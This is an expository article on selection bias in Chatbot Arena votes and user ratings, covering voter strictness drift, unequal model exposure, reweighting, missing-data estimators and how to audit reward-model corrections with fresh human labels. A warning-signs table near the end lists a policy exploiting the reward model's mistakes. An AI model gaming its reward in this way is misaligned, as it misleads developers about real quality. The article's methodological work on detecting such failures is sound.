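Arena's prompts cover many subjects. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. But this variety doesn't make the prompts representative. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention Star Trek and none mention Chaucer.

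The mix of languages also changes over time. By January 2024, 77% of all conversations had been in English. According to Singh and colleagues, the monthly share of prompts in other languages rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month, so a developer who trains on one month's data and tests on the next should remove repeated prompts from the test set.

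The choice of models is the easiest stage to correct. Arena gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score for all its responses. It doesn't draw all pairs equally often, so Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's loss by the probability of drawing its two models. If the site draws A and B in 10% of battles and A and C in 2%, each vote on A and C counts five times as much as a vote on A and B. This is inverse propensity weighting, and the site itself sets the propensities. Arena hadn't published its exact sampling rule when Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) wrote *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, so outsiders usually have to estimate the propensities from how often each pair appears.

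The decision to vote is harder to study. Every record in the log that Chen and colleagues used contains a vote, so the log can't show how many visitors read two answers and left without voting. Google Analytics counted more than a million visitors by March 2024, over ten times the number of people who had voted by January. These counts don't give a voting rate because visitors could also chat with a single model without voting.

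Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having Berkeley graduate students fact-check the answers in a random sample of comparisons. The students agreed with the voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. Voters preferred the stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, over Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, while two students preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement mostly to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors.

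How a site collects votes can affect the votes it gets. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these battles had longer and harder prompts, and more of them involved coding. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

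Arena now estimates both effects within its Bradley–Terry model and removes them from the scores. The same-company advantage may be a selection effect, since people who choose to chat with a company's model may already like its style. If so, a single adjustment removes the average advantage but leaves some bias when one company's users are more loyal than another's.

### Private tests and unequal exposure

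Singh and colleagues combined several data sources covering two million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. They found that some developers tested many hidden variants of a model before release, and that the site didn't require developers to publish every score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

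Publishing only the best score inflates it. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differed in quality, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 for twenty in the main text.

They also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

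In its reply, Arena points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap and that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers let the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That gain shrinks as new votes arrive, and about half would remain after the winning model collected another 3,000. Arena's figure includes only the gain from luck, while the simulated gain also includes the benefit of finding a better variant.

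For reward model training, selective publication is a minor problem, because the votes behind an inflated score are still real comparisons. Unequal exposure matters more, since it determines whose responses the dataset covers. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that proprietary models received 61.4% of the data and models with downloadable weights received 38.6%. Arena disputes how the paper presents the split, but its own figure for open models, 40.9%, is close. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

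Removing models can also distort comparisons. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts. In a simulation with four models, the prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because that model was never tested on the later tasks.

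Singh and colleagues then tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of training examples from Arena. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
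|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper concludes that the gains are specific to Arena. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the result doesn't show that a model's score on the live site would rise. MMLU is also a weak test of the paper's conclusion, because a model could improve on other open-ended questions without knowing more facts. The experiment does show that Arena data can greatly improve answers to Arena-like prompts, but a developer who expects different prompts would need to test on those.

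Arena has since changed some of its rules. When it has tested a model before release, it now labels the model's score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available. Developers can still test several hidden variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model, so Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation to publish every score.

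### Voters who became harder to please

People's standards can also change while the models stay the same. Chen and colleagues looked for this in 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only *frozen* models, meaning dated versions that developers had promised not to change and models with fixed public weights. They compared votes on the same pair of models in different months, so a difference in quality between models couldn't explain a trend.

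The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen model pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But the stronger model's share of *decisive* votes, those that picked a winner, was stable in 2024, changing by 0.00 points a month with a standard error of 0.13. It had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

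New voters joining the site don't fully explain the rise. Among voters whose recorded votes span at least a month, the same person's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also stricter from their first recorded vote. The trend remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty, and it also appeared during periods when the site's design didn't change.

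The likely explanation is that better models raised people's expectations, but the data can't confirm this, because the models improved at a nearly constant rate over the period. Voters may also have become better at noticing mistakes. In either case, a developer can't assume that "bad" meant the same thing in August 2024 as it did a year earlier.

This matters when a developer pools labels from different periods. Thumbs ratings and labels such as "acceptable" depend on raters' standards at the time. If people rated an old model's responses in 2023 and a new model's in 2024, a reward model trained on all the ratings may undervalue the new model's style because the 2024 raters were stricter. Comparisons are safer to pool, at least for 2024, because the same voter judges both responses at the same time. But the flat average could hide changes for particular pairs that cancel out.

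A developer can correct absolute labels for changes in voter strictness by continuing to collect judgments on a fixed set of reference models. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of battles between reference models in January and 25% in August. They also reject both answers in 18% of an old model's January battles against a fixed opponent, and in 24% of a new model's August battles against the same opponent. The new model looks 6 points worse, but subtracting the 10-point rise in strictness gives it a rate of 14%, which is 4 points better than the old model's.

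Chen and colleagues tested this correction on eighteen frozen models. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in strictness using only pairs that didn't include it. The correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

The method assumes that the change affects all models equally. The data roughly support this, since the trend was 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest third. However, frozen models still receive new prompts, so harder questions could be mistaken for stricter voters. Showing people the same saved prompts and answers each month would avoid this problem. A company that wants to satisfy today's users should also keep the uncorrected ratings, because its model has to meet their current standards.

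### Careless votes and close rankings

Some visitors may vote without reading the answers. To test how this could affect rankings, Zhao and colleagues replaced some of 55,000 public Arena votes with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th place to 34th and Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7B stayed in 21st. They could not estimate how many real votes are careless.

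Random votes don't favor either model, but they make models look more alike. When two models have similar scores and few votes, a little extra noise can reverse their order.

A few genuine votes can also decide a close ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing two votes (0.003%) from an Arena dataset changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the new top model had lost to a much weaker one. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley–Terry scores. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, one loss pulls its score down 19 times as strongly as one win pushes it up.

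This result is a reason for caution about close leaderboard positions but not about the dataset as a whole, because two votes would barely affect a reward model trained on tens of thousands.

Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues had tried an earlier method that compared each user's votes with past votes on the same models. At its stricter setting, it caught 13 of 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary users. The ordinary users had each cast at least 50 votes. In the log Chen and colleagues studied, the average voter cast fewer than four, which is too few to tell carelessness from unusual taste.

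### Reweighting prompts toward the intended use

A developer can do more about the mix of prompts. Suppose half the votes on two models, A and B, involve coding, but the developer is building an assistant for which coding will be only 20% of use. The developer has 10,000 decisive votes:

| Type of prompt | Votes | A's win rate | Share of intended use | Weight per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5,000 | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
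| Everything else | 5,000 | 44% | 80% | 1.6 |

In the raw data, A wins 52% of the time. Each weight is the type's share of intended use divided by its share of votes. After weighting, A wins 47.2% of the time (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 44%), so B moves ahead. The 95% range is about 46.1% to 48.3%, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

The weighted votes have an effective sample size of about 7,350. Prompt weights reduce the effective sample size far less than weights based on the probabilities of long responses, because there are only two types of prompt and both are common. A developer can apply the same weights to each pair's loss when training a reward model.

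The result depends on how the developer sorts the prompts. In October 2025, Arena narrowed its coding category because the category had included prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks. Broad categories can also hide differences between prompts. Arena's coding prompts may contain more puzzles than a company's users would ask, and each puzzle would get the same weight as an ordinary programming question.

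*Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) lets each model's score vary with an embedding of the prompt instead of using fixed categories. To compare models A and B on a chosen subject, the method also uses votes that link them through other models, such as votes between A and C and between C and B. It can then weight the prompts to match a different mix, for example when a new group of users asks about different sports.

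Neither approach helps if voters and nonvoters disagree about the same prompt. Suppose only one in five visitors votes after reading two answers to a non-coding prompt. The voters prefer A 44% of the time, but those who don't vote would have preferred it 52% of the time. Among all visitors, A's share is 50.4%. If coding voters are typical of all visitors with coding prompts, A's share across the intended mix is 52.3%, so A should be ahead. Reweighting would still give 47.2%, because it assumes that nonvoters have the same preferences as voters who ask the same type of question.

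### Modeling which comparisons are observed

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, treat a leaderboard as a missing-data problem much like the one in recommender systems. The data form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of models. A cell has a value only if someone compared those two models' answers to that prompt. Their Arena dataset has 32,980 prompts and 20 models, or 190 possible pairs. With one comparison per prompt, only one cell in 190 has a value.

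This table is finite, unlike a table of every response a model could write, so the recommender methods apply almost unchanged. Frauen and colleagues use the doubly robust construction, in which one model predicts the result in every cell and another estimates the propensity of each comparison from the prompt.

A language model's Borda score is the average of its estimated win rates against all its opponents. The method can also produce scores like those of the Bradley–Terry model without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences exactly.

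In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, the method's 95% ranges for Borda scores contained the true values in 94–97% of runs, compared with only 15–20% for ranges based on predictions alone. On the Arena data, the corrected rankings mostly matched an earlier Bradley–Terry ranking, so the main benefit was a more accurate margin of error. Frauen and colleagues warn that estimates become unstable when some pairs rarely appear.

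Their method assumes that comparisons are missing at random given the prompt, which they describe with a toxicity score and 100 numbers that summarize its wording. The assumption is reasonable for the choice of models, because the site's software makes that choice before anyone has seen the answers. It is much less safe for the decision to vote, since visitors have read both answers by then. When a visitor leaves without voting, the prompt doesn't appear in the dataset, so the estimated propensities describe only which models were compared on prompts that got a vote.

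Frauen and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can't remove the bias if the assumption fails, and suggest calculating a range of possible scores instead. In the example where one visitor in five votes on non-coding prompts and A wins 44% of those votes, A's true share among all visitors could be anywhere from 9% to 89%. If the developer assumes that nonvoters' preferences differ from voters' by at most 10 points, the range narrows to 36–52%, so the developer still can't tell which model most visitors prefer.

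## Testing whether a correction has worked

A developer who reweights votes or fills in missing judgments has to assume something about the judgments that nobody recorded. The developer can't test that assumption with the corrected dataset, so an audit needs some new judgments from a random sample.

### Why held-out data can't reveal the bias

Developers usually test a reward model on part of the dataset that they set aside before training. That part went through the same selection as the rest. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, most preferred the short reply, but two-thirds of the votes went to the detailed one because users who preferred it were three times as likely to vote.

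About two-thirds of the votes in any random held-out slice will also favor the detailed reply. An uncorrected reward model that rates the detailed reply higher therefore scores 67% on the slice, while a properly corrected one that rates the short reply higher scores 33%. The held-out test ranks the uncorrected model first, even though its rating matches the preference of only 40% of all 10,000 users, compared with 60% for the corrected model.

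Weighting the slice doesn't solve this. If the weights assume that people who prefer detailed answers vote three times as often, the corrected model wins the weighted test whether or not the assumption is true.

The same limit applies to responses. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that a fixed set of responses can't, in general, reveal the risk from responses a model would write itself.

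### Start with the weights

If the correction uses importance weights, the developer should first report the effective sample size, the largest weights and the share of the total weight that the top 1% of pairs carry. These checks require no new labels. The average weight before normalization should be close to 1. In a simulation in *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), almost all the weights were near zero because the old and new distributions barely overlapped. The doubly robust correction then had almost no effect, so the estimate depended almost entirely on the predictions.

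A high effective sample size doesn't prove that the weights work. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared ways to rank five language-model setups on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-5 in place of human judges. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%, but the weighted estimates put only 47% of model pairs in the right order, about as good as guessing. Scoring fresh responses with a calibrated AI judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

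Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to poor coverage. To measure coverage, they find the cutoff for average surprise per token that 90% of the new model's own responses fall below, then calculate the share of old responses that also fall below it. For models that differed meaningfully from the old one, the share was only 19–49%. They advise against relying on old data when the share is under 70%, though they set that threshold for a dataset of about 5,000 prompts.

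A developer can test the weights before trusting them by comparing the old model with a copy of itself, which should make every weight 1. In one such test, errors in the recorded token probabilities cut the effective sample size to 26% of the actual sample size.

### Have people label fresh responses

Next, the developer generates new pairs of responses from the current policy, using the same settings as the product, and has people judge every pair in a random sample of them. If annotators can skip pairs, the developer should record each skip.

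*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates two reasons a reward model may do worse on new data, changed prompts and changed responses. To isolate the effect of changed responses, the developer can have the current policy answer the prompts from the held-out old pairs again. The same annotators should judge the old and fresh pairs in mixed order, without knowing which is which, because a change in annotators could otherwise look like a change in the reward model. The developer can then use a separate sample of recent prompts to test the effect of changed prompts.

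Accuracy can also fall because the fresh pairs are harder to judge. Suppose people split 80–20 on each old pair, because the responses came from very different models, and 70–30 on each fresh pair. A perfect reward model would score 80% on the old pairs and 70% on the fresh ones.

The developer can detect this by having a second person judge each pair. In the example, two people would agree on 68% of old pairs and 58% of fresh ones, which would show that opinion is more evenly split on the fresh pairs. The developer can also check the reward model's calibration. Among pairs where the model gives one response a 70% chance of winning, people should choose that response about 70% of the time.

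*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a similar test on questions with known answers. The researchers calibrated an AI judge on answers from four other models, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. Across 25,600 answers that Qwen wrote during training, the judge's stated probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for a standard judge. An answer key supplied the labels, so the result doesn't show whether calibration would last as well on questions of taste.

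If the developer has calibrated an AI judge to human labels, a small sample for each new policy can show whether the calibration still holds. Landesberg and Narayan check whether the average difference between true and predicted scores is zero. Their judge passed for three of the new policies but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. Errors can cancel out in an average, so they suggest also checking each tenth of the score range.

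### How many labels a five-point fall requires

Suppose the reward model is 75% accurate on old pairs and the developer wants to detect a fall to 70%. With an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of labels in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.30\big]}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

With 1,250 labels in each group and measured accuracies of 75% and 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy is about 1.5 to 8.5 points. With only 400 labels in each group, the test would reliably detect only falls of about 9 points or more. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this kind of calculation. By Lambert's estimate, 1,250 fresh labels cost $1,250 to $12,500, and relabeling the old pairs as well doubles the cost.

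*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing results question by question when two tests use the same questions. If the reward model's successes on old and fresh pairs for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, about 1,000 prompts are enough.

A test needs more pairs when the judgments are correlated. If the developer samples five fresh pairs per prompt and the results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs about 2,250 pairs instead of 1,250. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. So it is better to label one pair for each of many prompts than many pairs for a few.

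A test that finds no clear fall doesn't prove there wasn't one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by fixing a tolerance in advance. With a tolerance of five points and 1,250 labels per group, a measured fall of one point has a range of about −2.5 to 4.5, so the developer can rule out a five-point fall. If the measured fall is two points, the range extends to 5.5 and a five-point fall remains possible.

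### Accuracy depends on whose responses the test contains

Public benchmarks are cheaper than fresh labels, but their responses come from other models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, mostly with responses from 20 models. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling.

RewardBench 2 was much less useful for choosing a reward model for PPO. Reward models that suited the policy produced similar results, even though their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some high-scoring models did much worse because they were built on a different base model from the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

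*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also finds that a reward model's accuracy on a policy's own training prompts predicts the policy's improvement much better than its accuracy on RewardBench 2 does. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after training.

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models on responses from a different pool of 20 language models. For every two reward models, they picked the ten pairs of responses on which the models' scores disagreed most, and used Claude Sonnet 4, not a person, as the judge. When two models disagree, only one can match the judge, so the average agreement is about 50% however good the models are. The model that leads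 RewardBench 2 came last, agreeing with the judge on only 24.9% of its pairs, but that doesn't mean it is usually wrong, because the pairs were chosen for disagreement.

Even high accuracy on the right kind of response doesn't guarantee a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges to compare stories. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. But in online DPO, the judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference in policies.

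### Compare the methods at equal cost

The final test compares a policy trained with the correction to one trained without it. If the correction uses 1,000 new labels, the uncorrected method should get the same 1,000 as ordinary training data. Both methods should also use the same number of training steps, fresh responses and newly trained reward models. Without these controls, the developer can't tell whether an improvement comes from the correction or from the extra resources.

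People then compare responses from the two policies on new prompts, without knowing which policy produced each response. About 780 comparisons, not counting ties, are enough to detect a true win rate of 55%. If the developer is correcting for who chooses to vote, the judges must come from a random sample of users, because volunteers would reintroduce the same bias.

More labels don't remove the random variation between training runs. If win rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs, roughly as in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Training each method five times and comparing the averages reduces this to 1.6 points. To decide when to stop training, the developer should also use different labels from those in the final test.

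### Checking a reward model against Arena ratings

An outside source of human judgments can provide another check. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, compared reward models' scores with Arena's Elo ratings, which predict how often one model should beat another:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{Elo}_B - \text{Elo}_A)/400}}$$

Five reward models scored many language models' answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval. Models with higher Elo ratings generally got higher scores, but some scored much higher than their ratings justified. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model that had gone through preference training.

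The *mismatch degree* is the gap between the win rate implied by the reward model and the one implied by Elo, divided by the larger of the Elo win rate and one minus that rate. If a language model is 50 Elo points below its opponent, Elo implies that it should win 43% of the time. If the reward model implies 80%, the mismatch degree is 0.37/0.57, or about 0.65.

To correct the problem, Zhu and colleagues subtract a constant from the overrated model's scores until the win rates match. They then relabel pairs of responses with the adjusted scores and retrain the reward model on them. They also retrain it on the same pairs without the adjustment, which is the right control. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences between good and bad responses:

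| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Original | Retrained, no adjustment | Retrained, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

The adjustment added 0.6 points on average compared with the control. It may also have overcorrected in places. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones before the adjustment, but only 0.6 times as often afterward. Subtracting a constant penalizes all of a model's answers, including the good ones.

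Arena ratings are also subject to selection. Zhu and colleagues assume that the site represents "a universal distribution of real-world prompts", but its voters are volunteers who write their own prompts. The reward models also scored answers to AlpacaEval's questions instead of Arena's, which could account for some of the mismatch. A large mismatch justifies investigating a reward model, but it doesn't show whether the reward model or Arena's voters better match the preferences of a particular company's users.

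### What missing feedback could hide

For voluntary ratings, the developer can calculate the full range of possible results. Suppose users rate 5% of responses and 80% of those ratings are positive. The positive ratings cover 4% of all responses. If users disliked every unrated response, overall approval is 4%. If they liked every one, it is 99%. In general, if users rate a share $s$ of responses and a share $q$ of the ratings are positive,

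$$sq \;\le\; \text{overall approval} \;\le\; sq + (1 - s)$$

A random follow-up would narrow this range, but more ratings at the same rate would not. Suppose the company picks 400 unrated responses at random and asks the users who received them what they thought. If all 400 reply and 62% liked the response, overall approval is 4% + 0.95 × 62%, or about 63%, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

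Many users won't reply. If only 240 of 400 do, and 62% of them liked the response, the other 160 could have liked all of theirs or none. Overall approval is then between 37% and 77%, before allowing for sampling error. Asking 4,000 users would leave the same gap if 40% still didn't reply. Following up several times with a small sample, or paying people to answer, is usually better than sending one request to a large sample.

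### Sensitivity analysis

The full range is often too wide to guide a decision. Assuming that judgments are missing at random, as Frauen and colleagues do, gives a single estimate, but it may be wrong. A *sensitivity analysis* is a compromise that calculates how the result changes as selection on unseen preferences gets stronger.

Let $k$ be how many times as likely satisfied users are to rate a response as dissatisfied users. The true odds of approval are the odds in the ratings divided by $k$. If 80% of ratings are positive, the odds are 4 to 1, which gives:

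| $k$ | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 50% |

The conclusion that most users approve therefore holds unless satisfied users are at least four times as likely to rate as dissatisfied users. The follow-up can show whether that is plausible, which ratings alone can't. Overall approval of 63% implies that $k$ is about 2.4, with a range of roughly 1.9 to 2.9. The company could use that range for later months and repeat the follow-up after any change to the product or the model.

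Comparisons between models can be more fragile. Suppose 80% of ratings for model A are positive and 76% for model B, and let $k$ be how many times more likely satisfied users are to leave a rating than dissatisfied users. If $k$ is the same for both models, A satisfies a larger share of its users, whatever the value of $k$. But if $k$ is about 26% higher for A, perhaps because its friendlier tone prompts satisfied users to leave ratings, the two models satisfy the same share.

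The same method works for training a reward model. If the developer suspects that people who prefer longer replies vote more often, it can divide the weight of every vote for a longer reply by $k$ and retrain. In the example with 10,000 users, setting $k$ to 3 reduces the 240 votes for the detailed reply to the equivalent of 80, so the short reply has 120 of 200 votes, the correct 60%. The developer can repeat this with $k$ at 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and report the smallest value that changes which policy it would release.

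### What each kind of evidence proves

Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from substitutes for human judgments, and each substitute leaves different questions open:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated missing labels | The method works when selection follows the programmed rule | Whether real users follow that rule |
| A substitute reward model | The policy improves by that model's standards | Whether people agree, especially about unfamiliar responses |
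| An AI judge | Another model also prefers the new responses | Whether the judge has the same biases as the reward model |
| Voluntary votes | The people who vote prefer the new responses | What everyone else prefers |
| Human labels on a random sample of fresh responses | The people sampled prefer the new responses | Other populations, later policies and long-term effects |

Simulations are most useful for ruling methods out, because a method that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work elsewhere. Passing a simulation may be weak evidence that a method works if, as with ImplicitRM, the simulation leaves out the problem the method was meant to solve.

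A substitute reward model can also be wrong. The one used by Raychev and colleagues agreed with labels based on Reddit votes for 79% of human-written story pairs. That figure does not measure how well the model judges stories from a policy that has learned to write for high scores.

AI judges can correctly identify which of two models people prefer overall but overstate how often people prefer it. In a small blind comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four AI judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. The majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, and called the rest ties.

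### Signs of a false success

A developer can test importance weights by repeating the training twice, first with every weight set to one and then with the weights shuffled among the pairs. The run with equal weights shows whether reweighting made any difference. Shuffled weights are as uneven as the real ones but no longer match the right pairs, so the second run shows whether it mattered which pairs got more weight. If the gain remains in both runs, the correction didn't cause it. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments left open whether the correction caused the gain.

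Other warning signs include:

| What the developer sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gain disappears when the uncorrected method gets the same labels and training | Extra data or computing caused it |
| Only the training reward model's score improves | The policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes |
| The corrected model wins only on a test that uses its own weights | The test assumes that the correction is right |
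| Much stronger weights make no consistent difference | The weights have little effect |
| The gain appears in one run out of several | Luck |
| One of many corrections tested shows a small gain | Luck; with five useless corrections, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23% |

The developer should also test the audit itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and tests cases with a known difference. For a preference dataset, the developer could take a fully labeled set, delete two-thirds of the labels that favor the shorter response, and apply the correction. If the correction can't recover the original result, or the audit doesn't detect the failure, neither is ready for real data.
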